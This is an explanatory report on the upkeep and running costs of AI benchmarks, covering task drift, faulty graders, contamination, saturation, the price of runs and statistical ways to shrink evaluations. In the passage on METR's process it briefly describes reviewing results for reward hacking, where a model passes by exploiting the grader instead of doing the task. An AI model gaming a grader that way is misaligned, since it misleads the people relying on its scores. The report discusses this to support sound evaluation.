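# Maintenance costs of AI evaluations: keeping benchmarks functional, current and affordable

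## Why an evaluation needs upkeep after it is published

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed, named set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model. Lawmakers use benchmarks too. Several provisions of the European Union's AI Act involve them, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues noted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

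A benchmark needs upkeep after it is published because the software around its tasks changes, people find mistakes in the tasks, and models get better or learn the answers. To keep the scores trustworthy, someone has to keep paying for checks, repairs and new tasks.

### One task, from instruction to score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. The agent works by typing commands into a computer's terminal. In one task, query-optimize, it has to make a slow database query run faster.

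Each task is a folder with four main parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The instruction describes the job in ordinary English. The environment is a container, an isolated computer setup with the software and files the job needs. The grader is test code that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The reference solution is a known correct answer, which maintainers run to check that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. The task also limits processors, memory and time. Some evaluations also cap tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

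A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Terminal-Bench comes with one called Terminus-2. In a repeated loop, the model reads the terminal's output and chooses what to do next, and Terminus-2 sends the keystrokes to a session that stays open throughout. For query-optimize, that would mean reading the query, timing it, rewriting it and timing it again. When the agent stops or reaches the time limit, the test code runs and returns a pass or a fail.

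Models' results vary between attempts, so Anthropic recommends several attempts per task in its guidance on agent evaluations. A Terminal-Bench score is the share of tasks solved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used 36 of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 initially solved 21 of them, for a score of 58.33%. On the full set, each task is worth about 1.1 points, so a few bad tasks can determine which of two close models scores higher.

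The query-optimize task was at least partly flawed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the task's test code required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction never mentioned. An agent could therefore fail for speeding up the query in an ordinary way, by adding an index to the database.

Time limits can mislead in a similar way. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in Terminus-2. Most of that gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so it mostly reflected a difference in speed rather than ability.

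### Why agent benchmarks have more to go wrong

The older kind of benchmark is a static question set, which consists of a list of inputs, the desired output for each, and a metric that scores the model's answers. It has much simpler versions of most of the parts above.

| Part | Static question set | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A question | A description of a job |
| Environment | None | A container with software and files, sometimes live websites |
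| Grader | Usually a comparison with an answer key | Test code, a person or another model |
| Reference solution | The answer key | A worked solution that has to run |
| Limits | Length of the answer | Time, memory, processors, tokens |
| Harness | A short script that sends the questions | Software that manages tools and many steps |

The parts of an agent task also have to be compatible. The grader must check for what the instruction requires, the reference solution must run in the environment, and the limits must be high enough for both the solution and the test code. Changing one part can make it incompatible with the others.

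Question sets need upkeep too, because someone has to run the code that comes with them. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks on subjects such as hallucination and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the public code, allowing up to four hours for setup and debugging. Only 39% of the repositories ran without changes. The manual checks took more than 220 person-hours, or roughly eight hours for each of the 27 public repositories. One cause of failure was an update to OpenAI's Python library, which broke programs that did not specify a version. When users patch the code in their own ways, scores from different papers may no longer be comparable.

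### How an evaluation loses value

Task drift is a change in a task after release, caused by a change in something outside it. The task may install a package, call a public service or read a web page, all of which change over time. Drift usually appears as a sudden drop in scores on one task for strong and weak models alike, and the reference solution often fails too. Drift can also raise scores. In the Terminal-Bench task overfull-hbox, a broken environment left the grader without the correct data to check answers against, so it passed work it should have rejected. After the repair, Buchanan and colleagues saw the average pass rate fall from 53.3% to 36.7%.

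Other faults are in a task from the start, but nobody notices them because early models fail the task anyway. A later, more capable model may then solve the task in a way its author had not anticipated and still be marked as failing. The sign of such a fault is that even strong models almost never pass the task. The average pass rate on one Terminal-Bench task, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80% after maintainers repaired its test code.

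Hidden faults in a benchmark can make progress appear to level off. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's February 2026 post *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests. In one case, the tests checked three fixes while the task description named only one. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that did exactly what the descriptions asked might struggle to get much past 84%, which is close to the best score already reached.

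Contamination, the presence of tasks or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. A contaminated model does better on old public tasks than on fresh ones of the same kind. It may also pass a task whose tests check for something missing from the instructions, which is hard to do without having seen the task before. OpenAI's second complaint about SWE-bench Verified was that models had been trained on the material. The same total could therefore reflect both points lost to bad tests and points gained from memory, which can't be separated using the total alone.

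Benchmarks can also saturate, which means the top models score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this with a saturation index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which estimates how much the gap could vary by chance. If that ratio is R, the index is exp(−R²). It is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

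That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop very large test sets from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 93% on a set of 400 questions. The index is about 0.89 (high saturation) if the set is treated as having 20 questions, but about 0.10 (low) if all 400 are counted. When the researchers compared the two methods, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five. So the ranking deserves more trust than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

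Top models can also bunch together well below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and faulty tasks are one possible cause.

Rising cost is harder to spot because it doesn't necessarily change any score. Evaluators may leave some models untested or run fewer attempts per task, which makes the averages noisier. Agents that work for longer use more tokens and machine time. Buchanan and colleagues tried their longer time limits on only some of their agents because of the expense, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high score on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

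### Maintenance debt and the four kinds of cost

Drift and hidden faults create what Buchanan and colleagues call benchmark maintenance debt, the backlog of faulty tasks that someone must repair or remove before anyone can trust the scores. Careful work before release does not prevent it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat its tests, but within months its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks, and a later audit found problems in roughly 30% of the benchmark. The debt also grows while nobody is working on the benchmark, because packages and websites keep changing.

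When tasks leak or become saturated, someone has to write new ones. Repairing the old tasks does not help, because nothing in them is broken. It therefore makes sense to separate four kinds of cost.

Developers pay once to build a benchmark. This covers writing the tasks, graders and reference solutions, and often measuring how well people do on the same tasks (a human baseline). Running the whole benchmark costs money again for each new model, and that cost grows with the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the length of each attempt.

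The cost of repairing an evaluation is mostly labour. When a user reports a problem, a maintainer has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix has not changed what the task measures. Repairs can also mean paying for new runs, because old scores may not be comparable with new ones. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench to find out how much had changed.

Replacing tasks that have leaked or become too easy means writing new ones, and so paying part of the building cost again. One developer interviewed in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) plans for this from the start. He estimates an "expiration date" for every dataset he publishes, because he considers a prompt valid only until he shares it.

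### The life cycle in BetterBench, and later assessments

In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored benchmarks partly on maintenance. After talking to more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, they divided a benchmark's life into five stages. In design, developers decide what to measure and for whom. In implementation, they collect the data and write the scoring code, and in documentation, they explain how to use the benchmark and what its limits are. Maintenance means fixing bugs, answering users' questions and checking that the benchmark is still relevant. Retirement comes when models have saturated the benchmark, its subject no longer matters or something better exists. The developers should then tell users, archive the material and clearly mark the benchmark as retired.

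Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth up to 15 points, and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. Maintenance averaged 9.7, just below that threshold, compared with 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 6.1 for implementation. MMLU, a widely quoted set of exam-style questions, scored lowest for maintenance.

The maintenance mark depends on only three criteria: whether someone checked within the past year that the code was usable, whether users have a working channel for feedback, and whether the developers list a contact person. These criteria are sensible, but they mostly show that someone is still attending to the benchmark, so one with dozens of faulty tasks could in principle get full marks. The scheme is also easy to game, and its rules include a request that developers not update the date of the last code check without doing the check. The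 scheme gives no marks for retirement because assessors cannot judge how developers will retire a benchmark that is still in use.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) takes up that missing stage and proposes criteria for retirement. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, went at the problem from another side. Their scheme, BenchRisk, scores 26 benchmarks on five qualities, one of which is longevity: how well a benchmark guards against losing its value over time. On a scale of 100, AILuminate, a safety benchmark, got 75 for longevity and the private version of ARC-AGI got 52. No other benchmark got more than 28, and six got zero. (AILuminate shares at least one author with BenchRisk.)

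The two schemes can rate the same benchmark very differently. DecodingTrust, a test of trustworthiness, ranked second of 24 for maintenance in BetterBench, while the two parts of it that BenchRisk scored got 5 and 0 for longevity. BetterBench gives credit for open data because it lets other researchers check results, whereas BenchRisk gives credit for secrecy because it keeps answers out of training data. It isn't clear how much secrecy helps against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones.

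Maintenance is not normal practice, even though criteria for it exist. Li and colleagues interviewed five safety-benchmark developers, and only the one with the expiration dates regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. With only five interviewees, recruited mainly through professional contacts and social media, the study can't establish how common this is. But the reasons they gave are believable: too little time, too little money and not much incentive. One had meant to keep improving his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it.

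## Pricing one evaluation run

An evaluation run takes one model through a whole benchmark. Its cost is roughly:

tasks × attempts per task × (model use + computing + grading) × (1 + share repeated) + staff time

Model use, computing and grading are average costs per attempt. Model use is what the provider charges for the tokens the model reads and writes. Computing is the rent for the machines the agent works on, and grading is the cost of scoring the result. The share repeated is the fraction of attempts that evaluators have to rerun because of a problem outside the model, such as a browser crash. If one attempt in ten needs repeating, the share is 0.1 and everything except staff time costs 10% more.

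### Two benchmarks, priced part by part

In PaperBench, an AI agent gets one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, allowed up to 12 hours per attempt on a machine with one A10 GPU, a fairly modest data-centre chip for running AI software. They estimated that a 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 used $400 of tokens and that grading it with another model, o3-mini, cost $66. Renting the A10 adds $18, at the $1.50 an hour used in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The total is $484 per attempt, or about $9,700 for one attempt at each paper.

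Grading costs this much because the judge model processes around 50 million tokens per paper. Each paper has about 416 requirements on average, and the judge grades each one separately, processing the paper and the most relevant code every time. A stronger judge, o1, would have cost $830 per paper, twice as much as the attempt itself, and its grades matched those of human graders only slightly better than o3-mini's did (an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The cheapest judge cost $8 per paper but scored only 0.59. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each paper.

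MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) allowed up to 24 hours per attempt, also on one A10. One attempt at every competition can take 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at the same rental price. Hugging Face puts the total at about $5,500 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which processed 127.5 million input tokens and generated 15 million. Grading costs almost nothing, because a short program compares the agent's predictions with the right answers.

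| | PaperBench with o1 | MLE-bench with o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 papers | 75 competitions |
| Model use per attempt | $400 | about $37 |
| Computing per attempt | about $18 | $36 |
| Grading per attempt | $66 | close to zero |
| One attempt at every task | about $9,700 | about $5,500 |
| Three attempts at every task | about $29,000 | about $16,500 |

These prices are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they aren't a good direct basis for a budget. The cost proportions are more useful. Agent tokens make up 83% of the PaperBench bill, while the MLE-bench bill is about half tokens and half GPU rental.

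The 1,800 GPU-hours are also a maximum. Two of the three harnesses Chan and colleagues tried tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. The third kept prompting the model to improve its work until time ran out or the model had produced 500 candidate solutions. The GPU may not have been worth renting for every model. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error.

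Both teams made at least three attempts per task in their main experiments, but Chan and colleagues made 36 per competition with GPT-4o and 16 with o1-preview. At the prices above, the GPU time for GPT-4o's attempts would cost about $97,000. The extra attempts made the average more precise. GPT-4o's medal rate had a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made three attempts per competition.

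The cost of an attempt should include any API credit the agent spends, which is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear on the bill for the agent's own tokens. PaperBench agents, for example, had access to an OpenAI account with $1,000 of credit because some of the benchmark's papers involve experiments on OpenAI's models.

### How the harness, the token limit and the price multiply

The most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many agents through many benchmarks in the same way and records the cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. Costs varied widely between benchmarks. A run of ScienceAgentBench, which involves data analysis, cost $13 on average, while a run of Online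 Mind2Web, where agents operate real websites, averaged more than $450.

Prices differ even more within one benchmark. Hugging Face compiled these figures from the leaderboard in April 2026. Each is the price of running one agent through the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cheapest run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | $0.19 | $77 |
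| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published results | $2 | $510 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific algorithms | $0.12 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes software bugs | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Operates websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | $7.80 | $2,829 |

On every benchmark in the table, the most expensive run cost at least 250 times as much as the cheapest. This can happen when a harness sends the model the whole history of the attempt at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on. It has read about 1.3 million tokens after 50 steps and about 5 million after 100, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Providers' discounts for repeated text and harnesses that summarise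 older history reduce the effect on cost, and a token limit caps the total.

The cost also depends on the provider's price per token. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reading the history would cost about 13 cents for a 50-step attempt with Gemini and about $76 for a 100-step attempt with Opus. The Opus attempt would cost nearly 600 times as much because it would use about four times as many tokens, at 150 times the price. Kapoor and colleagues decided against running Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so that is about $67 per task, close to the $76 for the hypothetical 100-step attempt.

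More expensive runs often scored no higher. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and scored 42%. A two-point gap on 300 tasks could easily be chance, so the cheaper setup wasn't necessarily better, but the extra $1,400 bought no detectable improvement. The gap was larger on GAIA, where one agent solved 28.5% of the tasks for $2,828 and another solved 57.6% for $1,686.

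Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success is a fairer way to compare such setups. Erol and colleagues proposed this measure in 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes it in a review of ways to measure agents' abilities. Each success by the weaker GAIA agent cost about 3.4 times as much as one by the stronger agent. A model with a slightly lower score can also do better on this measure. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

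Kapoor and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The higher setting did the same or worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. Chance alone would give about 18, so the safest reading is that more reasoning didn't reliably help, rather than that it did harm. The "high" setting for the Anthropic models was only 4,096 tokens.

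The $40,000 covers computing and model use but not staff. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team built its shared harness, which cut the time to hours. The team also had to throw out TAU-bench runs it had already paid for, after discovering that one harness had real test examples in its prompts.

Technical failures are common enough to affect how many attempts need repeating. On three of the benchmarks, agents met a problem such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so 40% overestimates the share of attempts that need repeating. But an evaluator who budgets nothing for repeats is probably underestimating the cost.

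### Why one day of attempts takes METR one to two weeks

METR is best known for estimating models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model should be able to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains what one estimate involves. The explanation was the same in August and early September 2026.

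The work starts with getting access to the model. For an unreleased model, staff have to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, keeps no data.

Staff then try to get the model's best performance on a small set of practice tasks, a step known as elicitation. They choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Without this step, a badly matched harness could make a strong model look weak, and staff would find out only after paying for the full run.

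METR then runs the main set of tasks, making six attempts at each. This comes to about 1,000 attempts, which implies roughly 170 tasks. The run should take about a day, but in practice the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need fixing, and staff have to restart some attempts, though METR doesn't say how many.

Finally, staff check the results for reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, people look for others by hand, and several reviewers then decide the final scores. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, because a failure may only mean that the limit was too low.

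The process takes at least one to two weeks. Renting more machines would shorten only a small part of it, because most steps have to happen in order. Staff can't choose a harness before they have seen how the model behaves, and they can't settle the scores before the attempts are finished. Kapoor and colleagues cut the machine time for their runs from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. But providers limit how fast customers can send requests, which restricts how much extra machines can help and forced Starace and colleagues to give up on testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

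METR's figure is calendar time, so it can't be converted directly into a staff cost. If two people each spent half of a two-week period on one model, that would be 80 hours, or $6,000 at an assumed $75 an hour. This is more than one pass through MLE-bench costs at the prices above. For a benchmark that is cheap to run, labour could easily be the largest cost.

The one-to-two-week figure also predates METR's newest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on a new round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Longer attempts would lengthen the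 nominal day, and scoring by researchers costs much more than running test code.

### What larger token limits reveal

Raising the token limit can increase both the cost of a run and the agent's score. An agent that reaches its limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed. With more tokens, it can test its work, fix mistakes or try another approach.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models were released between May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) and March 2026 (GPT-5.4). The harness summarised the older parts of an attempt's history when the history became too long, and agents could submit answers repeatedly. Half of the attempts included feedback on whether an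 answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
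| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are uncertain, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual limits are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra tokens therefore help with software tasks, but most of the benefit comes before the limits in the table are reached. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving within the usual limit, even though that limit is small.

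A low token limit affects long tasks most. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time it would take a skilled person. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Taken literally, these figures rise much faster than the exponent allows, so they are only a loose guide.

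One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a token limit below 30 million.

The token limit can have a large effect on headline results. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the strongest models, that length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in that length was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models benefited more from the extra tokens.

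Raising the token limit 20-fold can make a run up to 20 times as expensive. The cybersecurity suite in McFadyen and colleagues' study had 71 tasks, each attempted five times. If every attempt reached the token limit and every token were billed at GPT-5's September 2025 input price of $1.25 per million, the run would cost about $1,100 at the lower limit and $22,000 at the higher one.

Actual bills should be lower, because many attempts stop before the token limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, fewer than 8% of attempts without feedback used all their tokens. Most of the others ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer and the harness cut it off. On Terminal-Bench, 34% used all their tokens. Raising the limit therefore costs most on benchmarks where agents keep working on problems they haven't solved.

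Feedback also affects the cost of a run. An agent that learns its answer is right can stop, while one without feedback may keep using tokens after solving the task. In the study, only 13% of Terminal-Bench attempts with feedback used up their allowance. But feedback also makes some benchmarks easier. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without, so evaluators who turn feedback on to save money can't compare their results with older ones.

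Evaluators can also divide the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose only from 67% to 70%, and only when the total token allowance was very large, because a short attempt at a software problem often runs out of tokens before making meaningful progress.

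AISI and HAL tested different things, which may explain why AISI's results seem to conflict with HAL's finding that more reasoning often didn't help. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues changed how much a model reasoned within an attempt, by a few thousand tokens at a time for the Anthropic models, while AISI's McFadyen and colleagues changed the length of the whole attempt by millions of tokens and used mostly newer models. AISI had earlier found that extra tokens rarely changed results on cybersecurity tasks until about November 2025, just after HAL's tests, when models began to make good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

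### Falling prices against rising token use

Token prices can drop quickly. By September 2025, OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% from its release price. But using five times as many tokens cancels out that cut. If the token limit rises 20-fold, as in AISI's cybersecurity comparison, and agents use all of it, the run costs four times as much even after the cut.

Reasoning models also made benchmarks more expensive to run. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what the testing firm Artificial Analysis paid to run models through seven benchmarks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $2,767, about 25 times the $109 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in text before answering. o1 produced eight times as many tokens, so its cost per token produced was also about three times as high. Artificial Analysis spent an average of about $430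 on each reasoning model it had tested and $30 on each of the other models.

High prices are not new, though. Hugging Face notes that in 2022, running a single commercial model through HELM, a large collection of question sets, cost up to $10,926. The price was high because those models were expensive to use.

Whether evaluation gets cheaper depends on what the evaluator wants to know. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2026), who found that the price of any fixed level of ability falls dramatically over time, while the price of the best available performance keeps rising. Checking whether a cheap new model can match last year's best should therefore cost less each year, but finding out how much the newest model can do may not.

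McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for the same work on four of the six benchmarks they analysed, counting only tasks that a model could solve. But the newer models' gains came mainly from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. An evaluator who keeps the old token limit saves money but risks underestimating each new model by more than the one before.

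Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the other costs of a run. If token prices fell by 80% while token use and GPU rents stayed the same, one pass through PaperBench would drop from about $9,700 to $2,200, because nearly all of its cost is tokens for the agent and the judge. MLE-bench would fall only from $5,500 to about $3,300, making it the more expensive of the two.

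## Cutting the cost of a run without losing the measurement

A maintainer can make a run cheaper by cutting the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each or the price of an attempt. They can also run the full benchmark only on the most promising models, or reuse results that someone else has paid for. Most of these savings make the score less accurate, and whether that matters depends on what the score is for.

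### More tasks or more attempts

A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons. The tasks are only a sample of those that someone could have written, and a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score's standard error includes both:

standard error = √((between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ attempts per task) ÷ tasks)

The between-task variance is large when a model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. The within-task variance is large when its results on the same task keep changing. More attempts reduce only the within-task part, while more tasks reduce the whole error. Suppose the between-task variance is 0.15 and the within-task variance is 0.06:

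| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 |

Making four attempts at each of the 100 tasks quadruples the bill but reduces the error by only half a point. Even unlimited attempts would leave it at 3.9 points. Spreading the same 400 attempts over 400 tasks would halve the error of a single attempt at each of the 100. But once a run uses the whole benchmark, someone has to write the extra tasks, so more attempts per task may be the only practical option.

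Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe a way to decide when more attempts stop being worthwhile. They maintain inspect_evals, an open collection of more than 70 evaluations. They run a model 10 times on 100 randomly chosen questions to estimate the within-task and between-task variances. They then look for the number of attempts at which the within-task variance, divided by that number, is much smaller than the between-task variance. In the example above, the divided variance is 40% of the between-task variance with one attempt and 10% with four. They don't define "much smaller", so the evaluator still has to choose a cutoff.

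The formula also applies only when the evaluator cares about tasks beyond the ones in the benchmark. If the evaluator only wants to know how well a model does on these exact 100 tasks, the between-task part disappears. The error is then 2.4 points with one attempt and 1.2 with four, so repeats help much more. The 0.5-point error that Chan and colleagues got for GPT-4o on MLE-bench, with 36 attempts per competition, appears to leave out the between-task part in this way.

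Some measurements, such as consistency, require repeated attempts at each task, no matter how many tasks a benchmark has. Hugging Face cites a result on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to be consistent over eight runs. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle customers alone probably cares more about the 25%.

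The standard error is also useful for cheap checks. When a full run is too expensive, inspect_evals contributors test a new implementation on a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. The result should be within 5% of the published one. If that means five percentage points, a correct implementation tested on 100 questions would miss the target about a quarter of the time, given the variances above. A miss is therefore a reason to run more questions before looking for a bug.

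### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely, at no extra cost, by looking at their results on each task rather than only at their totals. Suppose model A solves 63 of 100 tasks and model B solves 53. Both solve 50, A alone solves 13, B alone solves 3, and neither solves the other 34.

An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as independent, so the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 6.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is the 10-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or from −4 to 24 points, so B could be the better model.

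A paired comparison takes the difference between A and B on each task, which is 1 if only A succeeded, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is 3.9 points, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks. A's lead is now between about 2 and 18 points. An unpaired comparison would need around 320 tasks to be this precise.

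Pairing works because hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. This also makes extra attempts more valuable. If two models had the same chance of success on each task, the error in the difference between their scores would fall from 3.5 points with one attempt to 1.7 with four, using the variances from the table. Pairing requires the older model's result on every task, but many leaderboards publish only totals.

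### Choosing questions with item response theory

The simplest way to shrink a benchmark is to pick questions at random. Better methods require information about the questions, usually from the results of models that have already taken the full test. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for using such results. Exam designers developed it to measure people's abilities with tests such as the SAT.

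A common version gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question two numbers, a and b. The chance of a correct answer is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−aθ + b))

The number a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Together, a and b determine the difficulty: a test-taker whose ability equals b ÷ a has a 50% chance. Here are two questions with the same difficulty but different discrimination:

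| Question | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an answer reveals about ability. Here it equals a² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. At ability 1, the top question provides 16 times as much information as the other. At ability 4, a model almost always gets the top question right, and the question provides only about a hundredth of the information it did at ability 1. A question that separates today's models well can therefore be nearly useless for much stronger ones.

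Software estimates the models' abilities and the questions' numbers together by searching for values that fit a table of which models answered which questions correctly. When a new model arrives, the evaluator keeps the questions' numbers fixed and estimates only the model's ability.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory (IRT) to shrink several question sets. For MMLU, they had results from 395 models and used three-quarters of those models to estimate each question's IRT parameters. They allowed for several kinds of ability, since a model can be good at law and bad at physics. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar parameters and chose the question closest to the centre of each group as its anchor. Each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its group.

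A new model answers only the 100 anchors. The best-performing method combines the weighted score with a second estimate, which uses IRT to predict the model's results on the questions it skipped. This method cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error stayed within about 4 points for all but one very weak model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six question sets, 180 questions could replace 29,000.

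Sort & Search, introduced by Prabhu, Udandarao and Bethge in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, uses past results in a simpler way. They built two image-recognition benchmarks with more than 1.6 million test images each. The method sorts the images from easiest to hardest according to earlier models' results. It then tests a new model on a small sample, finds the point where its answers go from mostly right to mostly wrong, and counts every image on the easy side as correct. In a test with 31,000 models, this cut the computing from 180 GPU-days to 5 GPU-hours. It works less well for a model with unusual strengths, because a single order of difficulty can't represent them.

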